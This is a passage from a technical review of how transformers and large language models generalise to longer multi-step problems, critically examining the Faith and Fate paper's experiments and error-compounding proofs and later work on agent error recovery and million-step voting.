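The simpler method sometimes works better on longer inputs. In finding the smallest number in a list, networks that used only one layer did better on longer lists than two-layer networks, which went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum. This happens more often as lists grow. In both tasks, the better method was the one that could handle inputs that were rare in training but common at greater lengths, and we cannot predict which method that will be by counting layers or lines of code.

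The result does not refute the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues, because training on a single length violates its condition of varied data. Their own counting models also failed to extend to longer runs when all the training runs had the same length. But the result does show how much can depend on details that the idealised learners leave out. Huang and colleagues assume a learner that is trained on every short string and minimises a penalty. Henry and colleagues assume one that, in effect, draws random parameters until some setting fits the data. Gradient descent uses only a sample and adjusts the parameters step by step from a particular starting point. When Gatmiry and colleagues increased the initial scale of the second layer's weights from 0.010 to 0.013, the share of networks with the two-layer method rose from 26% to 100%. When they instead increased the first layer's scale to 0.012,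 the share fell to zero.

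## The "Faith and Fate" experiments

Most of the networks discussed so far were small and learned a single task from random initial parameters. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) tested whether large pretrained language models also fail when a problem needs more steps than the problems they have seen. The paper concludes that these models solve multi-step problems mainly by matching pieces of a calculation to pieces from their training data, which it calls linearised subgraph matching. It documents the failures well, but its evidence for this explanation is weaker.

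### Three tasks with many steps

The first task is to multiply two numbers of up to five digits each.

The second is Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about a row of houses. In one example, there are three houses, and the model must use six clues to complete a table of each owner's name, favourite sport and car. Three of the clues are that Arnold lives in the third house, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis and soccer fans are neighbours. The basketball fan must therefore live at one end of the row, and since Arnold has the third house, Eric has the first.

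The third task is to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Trying every possible choice takes too long for long lists, but dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems, needs only one pass from the end of the list to the start and a second pass to read off the choice. If a_i is the number at position i and b_i the best sum available from position i onwards, then

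$$b_i = \max(b_{i+1},\; a_i + b_{i+2},\; 0)$$

The three options are to skip the number, to take it and skip its neighbour, or to take nothing. For the example list, the best sums from the last position to the first are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

### The graph of a calculation

To compare problems of different sizes, Dziri and colleagues draw each solution as a computation graph. Each node is a value that comes up in the calculation, and an edge runs to it from each value it depends on. For multiplication they use the long method taught in schools, which consists of multiplying single digits, adding, taking the last digit of a result, carrying the rest and joining digits together. The graph for 7 × 49 then has 11 nodes:

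| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4 and 9, the input digits |
| 1 | 63 (7 × 9) and 28 (7 × 4) |
| 2 | 3 (the last digit of 63) and 6 (the carry from 63) |
| 3 | 34 (28 + 6) |
| 4 | 4 (the last digit of 34) and 3 (the carry from 34) |
| 5 | 343 (the three digits joined together) |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Reasoning depth is the highest layer number, which is 5 here. Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, or 11/5 = 2.2.

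Reasoning width uses each node's shortest path from an input instead. The value 34 is only two steps from the input 7, by way of 28. Three nodes are at distance 0, two at distance 1, three at distance 2 and three at distance 3. Dziri and colleagues define the width as the most common distance, but they want it to measure how many values the calculation must hold in parallel. The number of nodes at the most common distance fits that purpose better and gives a width of 3.

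All three measures describe one algorithm for the task. Multiplication has several algorithms, and a network might use a different one or none at all, so a deep graph does not prove that the network has to take many steps.

The graph also provides the scratchpad, which is the calculation written out so that each value comes after the values it depends on. A multiplication question takes about 20 tokens with its answer and about 250 with its scratchpad.

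### The scores in 2023

Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. With two 4-digit numbers, GPT-4's score fell to 4%, according to Dziri's summary (2023). Worked examples with scratchpads raised GPT-4's score on the 3-digit products to 92%, but the gain shrank towards zero on the largest problems. The team ran these tests between January and May 2023, and newer models do much better on products and logic puzzles.

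Pretraining might have included too few examples of these tasks, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (version text-davinci-003), meaning they continued its training on one of the tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Sizes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | up to 3 by 3 and 4 by 2 digits |
| Non-adjacent numbers | about 142,000 | lists of up to 5 numbers |
| Einstein's puzzle | about 41,000 | up to 4 houses and 4 attributes |

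The paper's appendix swaps the last two counts, but a calculation supports the main text. The lists contain whole numbers from −5 to 5, so there are 11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴ + 11⁵ = 177,155 possible lists of up to five numbers. The team used 80% of them, about 142,000, for training.

GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened when the team split the problems by the depth or width of their graphs instead of by size.

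Training on scratchpads for multiplication problems of at most 3 by 2 digits did not help with larger problems. Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, reads the paper's chart as showing 92% to 100% accuracy on the trained sizes and much lower accuracy on the others. Dziri and colleagues say the models failed completely on wider and deeper graphs.

Dziri and colleagues infer that a model which writes one token after another has a basic difficulty that step-by-step instruction cannot remove. But the larger problems also differed from the training data in ways unrelated to reasoning. The scratchpad refers to each digit by its place, as in "the digit in the tens place of 35". No factor in scratchpad training had more than three digits, so GPT-3 never practised a step that involved the thousands place. On the list task, GPT-3 often wrote answers shorter than the list.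 The counting models of Zhou and colleagues also tended to stop too early on long runs, although they had learned to count. Dziri and colleagues tried several versions of the multiplication scratchpad and kept the best one. They acknowledge that other ways of writing out the steps might give different results.

"Faith and Fate" also tested for grokking, in which a network learns the general rule long after its accuracy on the trained sizes has stopped improving. Researchers have observed this on other small tasks. The team trained GPT-3 on products for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, and on scratchpads for 30,000 steps, or 40 passes. The two runs cost $50,000 and $40,000. Accuracy on larger products did not improve in either case. As in the longest DeepMind runs, the extra training included no larger problems.

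Cost also limited the size of the training problems. "Faith and Fate" estimated that fine-tuning on all multiplication problems up to 5 by 5 digits would cost about $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

### Digits that are easy to guess

When the models got a product wrong, they often still got its first and last digits right. To explain this, Dziri and colleagues measure how much a few input digits reveal about one output digit. The entropy H(Y) of a digit Y is the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the input digits X are known. The relative information gain is

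$$\text{RelativeIG}(Y, X) = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

It is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if X determines Y completely.

The last digit of a product is easy to predict for a simple reason. Write the factors as 10a + b and 10c + d, where b and d are their last digits. Then

$$(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd$$

The first two terms end in zero, so the last digit of the product is the last digit of bd. For 48 × 39, it is 2, the last digit of 8 × 9 = 72.

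Before either factor's last digit is known, the last digit of the product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. This is less than the 3.32 bits of ten equally likely digits because 0 is much more common than the others. Knowing one factor's last digit reduces the entropy to an average of 2.36 bits, a relative information gain of about 0.22. For example, if the known digit is 5, the product can end only in 0 or 5, but if it is 7, the product can end in any digit.

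The table gives the paper's values for products of two 5-digit numbers, written with ten digits and so possibly with a zero in front.

| Output digit | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | last digit of one factor | 0.223 |
| Last | last digits of both factors | 1.000 |
| First | first digit of one factor | 0.199 |
| First | first digits of both factors | 0.793 |
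| Second | first digits of both factors | 0.088 |
| Second to last | last digits of both factors | 0.101 |

The middle digits require much more of the calculation. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) uses the example 48 × 39 = 1872, where the tens digit depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry of 7 from 8 × 9. These add up to 67, so the tens digit is 7. The models in that paper learned the outer digits of products early and the middle digits late.

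On the list task, the decision about the first number should be the easiest, because that number alone gives a relative information gain of roughly 0.7 about whether to take it. A negative number is never worth taking, and a large one usually is. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both predicted this decision with the highest or nearly the highest accuracy of any in the task.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that a model learns such correlations in training and uses them in place of the full calculation. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it followed small transformers throughout training. The networks had about 10.6 million parameters and received each digit as a separate token. When learning to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the outer digits of the product first and the middle digits last, as information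 gain would suggest.

In sums of four numbers, however, the same networks learned the highest digit first and the units digit last. The four units digits of the inputs determine the units digit of the sum, but knowing only three of them doesn't help to predict it. The first digit of any one input does help to predict the sum's highest digit, though it never determines it. Training evidently begins with correlations between single input digits and the output, even when another output digit follows a simpler exact rule. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest digit of each sum with a random one, the networks also failed to learn the lower digits.

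Pretrained models can also fail to use input digits that fully determine an output digit. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open models, by giving them two worked multiplication examples and then a new problem. On products of two 5-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned an average probability of 0.86 to the correct first digit but only 0.13 to the correct last digit. For Mistral, the figures were 0.99 and 0.22. Information gain predicts the opposite order, because the last digits of the two input numbers determine the last digit of the product, while their first digits only suggest its first digit.

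This may be partly because a model writes the last digit after all the others, which may already be wrong. When Gambardella and colleagues supplied the correct earlier digits, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43 for Llama 2 and 0.55 for Mistral, although the last digit does not depend on the earlier ones. Information gain therefore identifies shortcuts in a task, but a particular model may not have learned them.

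Even when a model does use these shortcuts, they explain only those answers that are partly correct. The fine-tuned GPT-3 usually got every digit of new 3-by-3-digit products right, so it must have had some way of producing the middle digits too.

### Have correct answers more familiar parts?

Dziri and colleagues propose that the model produces whole answers by recalling solved pieces of a calculation and joining them. To test this, they define the full computation of a node as the node together with everything it depends on in the graph. For the value 34 in 7 × 49, the full computation contains the three input digits, the products 63 and 28, the carry 6 and 34. The same piece would appear in the training example 7 × 249, because 249 also ends in 49.

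"Faith and Fate" then counted how often the full computations in a model's working on new problems appeared in the fine-tuning data. For both products and lists, these computations appeared much more often when the final answer was correct than when it was wrong, even among computations of the same depth. At greater depths, both frequencies approached zero because the training and test problems did not overlap.

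The paper treats this correlation as a sign of pattern matching, but the way the team counted could produce it without any influence of familiarity on accuracy. They took the pieces from the model's own working, including its mistakes. Suppose a model writes 7 × 9 = 56. The training data contain only correct working, so this piece has a frequency of zero, as does every later piece that builds on it. Wrong answers normally contain such mistakes, so their average frequency would be lower even for a model whose accuracy had nothing to do with familiarity. (If the comparison ignored the values in the nodes, all single-digit products would count as the same piece, and the frequency would no longer measure familiarity.)

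The training data also contained little natural variation in familiarity. In a complete list of products of given sizes, 7 × 9 occurs exactly as often as 3 × 4, because swapping one non-zero digit for another throughout the list only reorders it. Apart from the effect of zeros, correct pieces are rarer mainly because they are larger, and larger pieces also take more steps, so the comparison cannot separate familiarity from difficulty. A better test would make some pieces of the correct solution rare in training while keeping the problem size fixed.

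Gallagher notes another weakness, that the paper does not specify what kind of approximate matching it means. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) give an experimentally testable definition in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, and use tasks in which all problems are equally difficult.

In their simplest task, the input is three symbols from a set of 50. A random table turns the first two symbols into a hidden value, and a second random table turns this value and the third symbol into the answer. The network is trained only on inputs and answers. Suppose the pairs (3, 8) and (5, 1) lead to the same hidden value. The network could learn this because the two pairs give the same answer whenever the same third symbol follows them. It could then answer a new problem that begins with (3, 8) if the training data included the problem with (5, 1) and the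 same third symbol. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such substitutions. They measure the evidence for a substitution by the number of contexts (here, third symbols) that the two pairs share in the training data.

Success on new problems depended closely on this number. A GPT-2 model trained on 10,000 examples first learned to solve the test problems with the most evidence. Its accuracy on those with little evidence rose slowly, even over 50,000 passes through the data, and stayed at the chance level of 2% on problems that no chain of substitutions could connect to a training example. Every problem required the same two look-ups in random tables, so difficulty cannot explain the differences.

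Larger models did not need less data in any important way. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner which requires k shared contexts needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

where n is the number of symbols. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, and they measured 2.26. The exponent hardly changed when they increased the size of GPT-2 from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

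Transformers therefore do use pattern matching in this sense, and it has predictable limits. But Chang and colleagues chose random tables to exclude other routes to the answer. Multiplication has regularities that random tables lack. The order of the factors does not matter, and the same single-digit table applies at every position. A network could use these regularities to go beyond the substitutions its data support, so the experiment does not establish that GPT-3 worked by pattern matching alone.

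Another task from Chang and colleagues suggests a difficulty that depth and width do not capture. In this task, the second symbol affected the answer in two ways, through the hidden value and directly through the second table. Two pairs with the same hidden value were therefore interchangeable only if they also shared their second symbol. GPT-2 had much more trouble with this task, even when its training data contained most of the possible combinations, and having it write down the hidden value helped only partly. In 7 × 49, the 7 likewise enters both 7 × 9 and 7 × 4, but Chang and colleagues did not test multiplication, so whether it has the same problem remains open.

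### Errors in the written working

A scratchpad makes it possible to check each intermediate value. Dziri and colleagues call a node fully correct if its value, its calculation and everything before it are correct. They distinguish three kinds of error, which a faulty attempt at 7 × 49 can illustrate:

- **Local error.** The inputs to a step are correct but the calculation is wrong, as in 7 × 9 = 56.
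- **Propagation error.** The calculation is correct but an input is wrong. Carrying 5 from 56 is a correct step that gives a wrong carry.
- **Restoration error.** The value is correct although the calculation is wrong. If the model now writes 28 + 5 = 34, it has reached the right value by a false sum.

"Faith and Fate" analysed the errors of GPT-4 with examples in its prompt and GPT-3 after fine-tuning on scratchpads. Almost every node in the first layers of the computation graph was fully correct, but the share fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors, which carry over from earlier steps, were usually more common than local errors, which arise within a single step. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models can carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but cannot plan and combine them.

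Occasional mistakes would produce the same pattern. If a model makes one mistake at a random point in a chain of 20 steps and performs the others correctly, an average of 9.5 later steps inherit the mistake. Propagation errors then outnumber local errors by more than nine to one, even though the model combined its steps correctly. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a model that lacks the general rule from one that has it but executes it imperfectly. The paper also gives a theoretical argument about how such errors build up, which the next section examines.

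Correct answers from faulty working are harder to explain as slips, because the written steps cannot fully account for them. On 4-by-2-digit products, a size that scratchpad training did not include, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working with at least one error. (A separate model, trained without scratchpads, had seen products of this size.) Restoration errors were also common on the lists and puzzles.

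"Faith and Fate" suggests that the model remembered some products from pretraining, where questions with answers are more common than questions with intermediate steps. This could explain some cases, but there are 810,000 ways to multiply a 4-digit number by a 2-digit number, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain more than a fraction of them. The model may also have calculated part of the answer without writing it down, as the fine-tuned models without scratchpads did. The checking method may also raise the figure, because it marks a value as wrong when the expected graph has no matching value, even if the value belongs to a valid alternative calculation.

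The 82.3% is also a share of the correct answers only, so it does not show how many answers were correct. Still, it is the paper's best evidence that training on scratchpads did not make GPT-3 rely on the procedure it was writing out.

### Did sampling add errors?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then chooses one. For arithmetic, the natural method is to take the most probable token each time. Dziri and colleagues instead sampled at random, with a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling set to 0.7. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Nucleus sampling at 0.7 keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach 0.7.

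If the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.7, it is the only one left, and sampling cannot add an error. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the correct digit, 0.3 for a second and 0.1 for a third, the first two remain and the program picks the wrong one a third of the time. A model with these probabilities at each of the eight digits of a product would always be right if it took the most probable digit, but with the team's settings it would be right only (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, of the time.

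This matches GPT-4's score on 4-by-4-digit products, but the example is extreme, and no one has shown that GPT-4's probabilities were like those in the example. A model that had firmly learned the rule would also give the correct token a higher probability at each step. Sampling may well have lowered the scores, especially on long scratchpads, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from near-perfect accuracy to near zero. Repeating the tests while always choosing the most probable token would show how much sampling contributed.

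### Did the tokens hide the digits?

GPT-3's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, can put several digits into one token. The number 1872 might become "18" and "72", or a single token. The model must then learn which digits each token contains, and the same digit can appear in many different tokens. Poor performance on longer numbers might come from this encoding rather than from difficulty combining steps.

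To test this objection, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting from random weights, on about 90 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits. Each digit had its own token. The model still could not solve test problems that multiplied two three-digit numbers.

GPT2-XL, however, failed on 3-by-3-digit products, which were well within its training range. By contrast, the fine-tuned GPT-3 was near-perfect on the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. Because GPT2-XL had not learned the task, we cannot tell from its failure whether separating the digits would help a competent model with larger products. The control shows only that separating the digits was not enough to make this training run succeed.

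GPT2-XL's failure probably came from its training, not its architecture. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), GPT2-small, a much smaller model with the same basic design, was also trained from random parameters and reached an accuracy of 1.00 on products of up to 4 by 4 digits. The two experiments may have written the numbers differently or trained for different lengths of time, and either difference could matter a great deal.

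Other work suggests that the way numbers are encoded affects performance. Gallagher cites experiments by McLeish and colleagues in which transformers added numbers much longer than those in training once each digit was labelled with its place value. The same change helped much less with multiplication. Gallagher asks why such a specific repair would work for addition if subgraph matching were a general limit of transformers. Giving each digit its own token removes one source of failure, but Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers with such tokens still made systematic errors on other tasks. In sorting, they sometimes joined the first digits of one number to the last digits of another.

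### Training or architecture

Dziri and colleagues state that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, and they take the models' failures as a hint that the known upper limit on this class may be too high. This confuses what transformers can express with what they learn in training. An upper limit only excludes the problems outside it, and what GPT-3 learned from one set of examples does not determine whether a transformer can solve a given problem inside it.

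A transformer can represent 4-by-4-digit multiplication, since GPT2-small computed these products in a single pass per digit. The fine-tuned GPT-3 failed on them after training on smaller products. Unless its tokens made the task much harder to represent, it had learned a rule that worked only on the smaller sizes. "Faith and Fate" doesn't construct a transformer that can solve large puzzles or compute products of unlimited length, so its results leave open whether one exists.

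Even a proof that parameters chosen by hand can solve a task would not predict what training finds. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the results of small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. Many of the predictions that a task is easy rest on parameters chosen by hand, or on an upper limit on what transformers can do that does not exclude the task.

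A theory can also predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. Several of the theories attribute the failure on parity to expressivity, but the small transformers could not fit even their training data, which suggests a problem with optimisation. Transformers can also succeed where a theory predicts difficulty. C-RASP, the counting language whose predictions had held up well in earlier tests, classes a task of chained look-ups as hard, but Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that solved it on longer inputs.

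They also found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so a theory of language models has to account for their data and training as well as their architecture. This applies to *Faith and Fate* too. It tested only transformers, so it has no comparison with another architecture. The team also did not know what data GPT-3 was pretrained on, and could not change its tokeniser or inspect its internal activations.

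The fine-tuning experiments show that training GPT-3 on nearly all the small problems, in the formats the team used, did not give it a rule that worked on larger ones. The same architecture might have learned a different rule from a different format or encoding, and other researchers have since had more success with multiplication by changing these.

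## The argument that errors compound with every step

"Faith and Fate" also contains a mathematical argument that a solver which sometimes gets single steps wrong will usually fail on long enough problems. Dziri and colleagues prove one version for independent steps and another for steps that each start from the previous result. The conclusions follow if the assumptions hold, and several later experiments provide evidence on whether they do.

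### Steps that are independent of each other

The school method for multiplying a number by 4,628 is to multiply it by 8, 2, 6 and 4 separately, then add the four results with the right shifts. Suppose a problem has n separate steps like these and a final operation that combines their results. Suppose also that the solver always combines the results correctly but gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps. The probability that all n steps are right is then (1 − ε)^n.

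Wrong steps can still produce the right answer if their errors cancel. Let c_n be an upper limit on the chance that two different sets of step results combine to the same answer. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n + c_n\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)$$

When such coincidences are rare, the chance of success is close to (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, it is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. For an even chance of success over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.0007, or one error in roughly 1,440 steps.

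Dziri and colleagues apply this to multiplication. They conclude that if a model gets even one product of an m-digit number and a single digit wrong, its chance of correctly multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number tends to zero as n grows. But the errors may not be independent, because there are only ten digits to multiply by. A solver whose answer depends only on the two factors makes the same mistake whenever the same digit comes up. If its error rate is 1%, it gets all ten products right for at least 90% of m-digit numbers, and it never fails on those numbers, however long the other factor is. A language model's answers also depend on the surrounding text and random sampling, so its errors probably lie somewhere between this case and full independence.

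### Steps that build on each other

In the other version, the solver applies the same step n times, and each result is the input to the next step. Let s_n be the probability that the result is correct after n steps. It can be correct in two ways. Either the previous result was correct and the solver makes no new error, or the previous result was wrong and the solver returns to the correct one, which happens with probability at most c. Therefore

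$$s_n \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}) \;=\; (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

Starting from s_1 = 1 − ε and applying this repeatedly gives

$$s_n \;\le\; \frac{c}{c+\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon-c)^{\,n-1}\left(1-\varepsilon-\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}\right)$$

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the upper bound on success approaches c/(c + ε), the level at which new errors and recoveries balance. The table shows the bound for an error rate of 1%.

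| Chance of recovery per step (c) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The third row fits the earlier example of a network that occasionally flips its running parity by mistake. A second mistaken flip undoes the first, so c equals ε.

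The main text of "Faith and Fate" mistakenly states in both propositions that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases" exponentially with n. The accompanying inequalities and the proofs in the appendix show that it increases.

The table shows how much depends on c. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is much smaller than ε when a step has many possible results. If errors are spread evenly over N results, a solver with a wrong input reaches the correct output by chance only about ε/N of the time. This estimate covers only accidental recovery. A person can also recover by checking the calculation and finding the mistake. A language model could try the same, since it can still read the original problem and its earlier working, and the mathematics doesn't limit how often it would succeed.

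The proof for the list task also counts some harmless mistakes as failures. Suppose a model works on the earlier example list, 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, and writes 1 instead of 2 as the best sum for the last position. The other sums are still correct, because each is the largest of several options and the mistake doesn't change the largest one. The model then correctly chooses 3 and 5. But the proof requires the whole list of sums to be correct, so by its standard the model never recovers.

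### A limit on any imperfect solver

Neither proof uses any property specific to transformers, so both apply equally to a recurrent network, or to a person with pen and paper who gets 1% of steps wrong and never checks. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their propositions hold for any solver that is good but not perfect, and say they focus on transformers to match their experiments. In their discussion, however, they say that choosing one word at a time limits a transformer's ability to recover from errors. This amounts to claiming that c is small for transformers, which the proofs assume rather than prove.

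The argument also doesn't explain the sharp drop in accuracy just outside the training range. Suppose the fine-tuned GPT-3 solved 99% of the largest problems it was trained on. At the same error rate per step, it would solve 98% of problems with twice as many steps and 90% of those with ten times as many. Near-total failure on slightly larger problems means that ε rose sharply on unfamiliar inputs. The propositions take ε as given, so they cannot explain why it would rise. They describe a solver that makes mistakes in carrying out a roughly correct rule, but a jump in ε suggests that training selected a rule that works only on the trained sizes.

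### Error rates that rise during a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same equation to draw a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

On this argument, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the number is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the model's score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model complete tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success.

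They then tested whether the accuracy of each step stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that gave each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In every turn the model got one word and had to look up its value, add it to a running total and report the new total. The prompt supplied the method and the facts, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

Without a chain of thought, almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on a single turn. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty was in combining these operations while keeping track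 of the total.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn was scored as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem. They too became less accurate when the record contained errors.

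Assuming a fixed ε is therefore too optimistic for these models, since each mistake makes later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a record full of errors with more errors.

By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models, which wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task. It may also be because the system removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. Removing older turns also helped models that answered without reasoning first, but this works only when the most recent turns contain all the information needed for the next step. Telling models to check their previous total was less effective. It helped Gemma3 models early on but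 filled their context sooner, and Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

Another experiment put all the words into a single turn and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the fixed error rate per step that would produce this result if the model never recovered from an error.

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
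|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without a chain of thought, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six values. The implied rates are only a rough guide, because a reasoning model may correct some of its errors before it answers. A model also does not have to work out a sum in order, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are probably harder to do in parallel. They again found that a chain of thought greatly increased the number of steps the models could complete.

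### How often agents recover

More recent measurements come from agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as editing files or clicking on a web page. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives error rates that depend on the previous step:

| Setting | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
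|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors in these runs are clearly not independent. In software engineering, the two rates imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors were independent at that rate, an agent would complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake 37% of the time. Because the errors cluster, the figure is closer to 0.97^20, or 54%. An average error rate can therefore understate an agent's chance of finishing a task without errors.

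A correct step after a wrong one is not necessarily a recovery. An agent that picks the wrong file and then edits it competently takes one wrong step followed by several correct ones, and still fails. In 84.1% of the failed runs in the two settings, the last step looked correct on its own. Reading the software figures as ε = 0.03 and c = 0.6, which would allow a success rate of 95% on tasks of any length, may therefore overstate how often agents recover.

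*ReflectPO* (2026) measures recovery more directly. A language model judged runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks and found errors in 79% of the runs on one and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later recovered from only 18.74% of its erroneous steps. This figure counts recovery at any later point, so c, the chance of recovery at each following step, must be lower.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examine in more detail why agents do not recover. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error came a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures cannot be used to estimate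 c, because the sample contains only failed runs, and runs in which an agent corrected its error would often have succeeded. But they suggest that the failing agents often had the information they needed to recover.

Models also rarely corrected themselves in a simpler test. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models written arithmetic procedures to follow, and those that gave a wrong first answer almost never gave the correct one later in the same output. Average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower with 95 steps than with 5. A solver that had a fixed 0.65% chance of error at each step and never recovered would show the same fall, although an average over many models could hide quite different patterns.

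### A million steps without an error

A solver that rarely recovers can still complete a long task if ε is small enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues achieved this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Apple researchers had earlier used the puzzle to test reasoning models. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

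The team, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, used a separate call to a language model for each move. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which does not produce a long chain of thought by default. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy:

1. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

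On each call, the model returned a move and the new position, and a program passed these to the next call. No call included the earlier history, so the length of that history could not affect accuracy. As the number of disks increased in preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same.

For each move, the program sampled several answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

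$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, taking a single answer per move would give practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The team required a lead of three, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need slightly more votes per step.

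The formula assumes that errors in different answers to the same step are independent. If they are, an error rate of one in 1,000 means the first two answers should both be wrong on about one of the million moves. This happened much more often when the team accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The team therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, which reduced the number of shared mistakes.

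One move still needed 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. The correct answer won because it was the most common. If a model makes the same mistake more than half the time on a step, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped with their running totals. A likely reason is that all their votes in a given turn were based on the same history, including any earlier mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the current position. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

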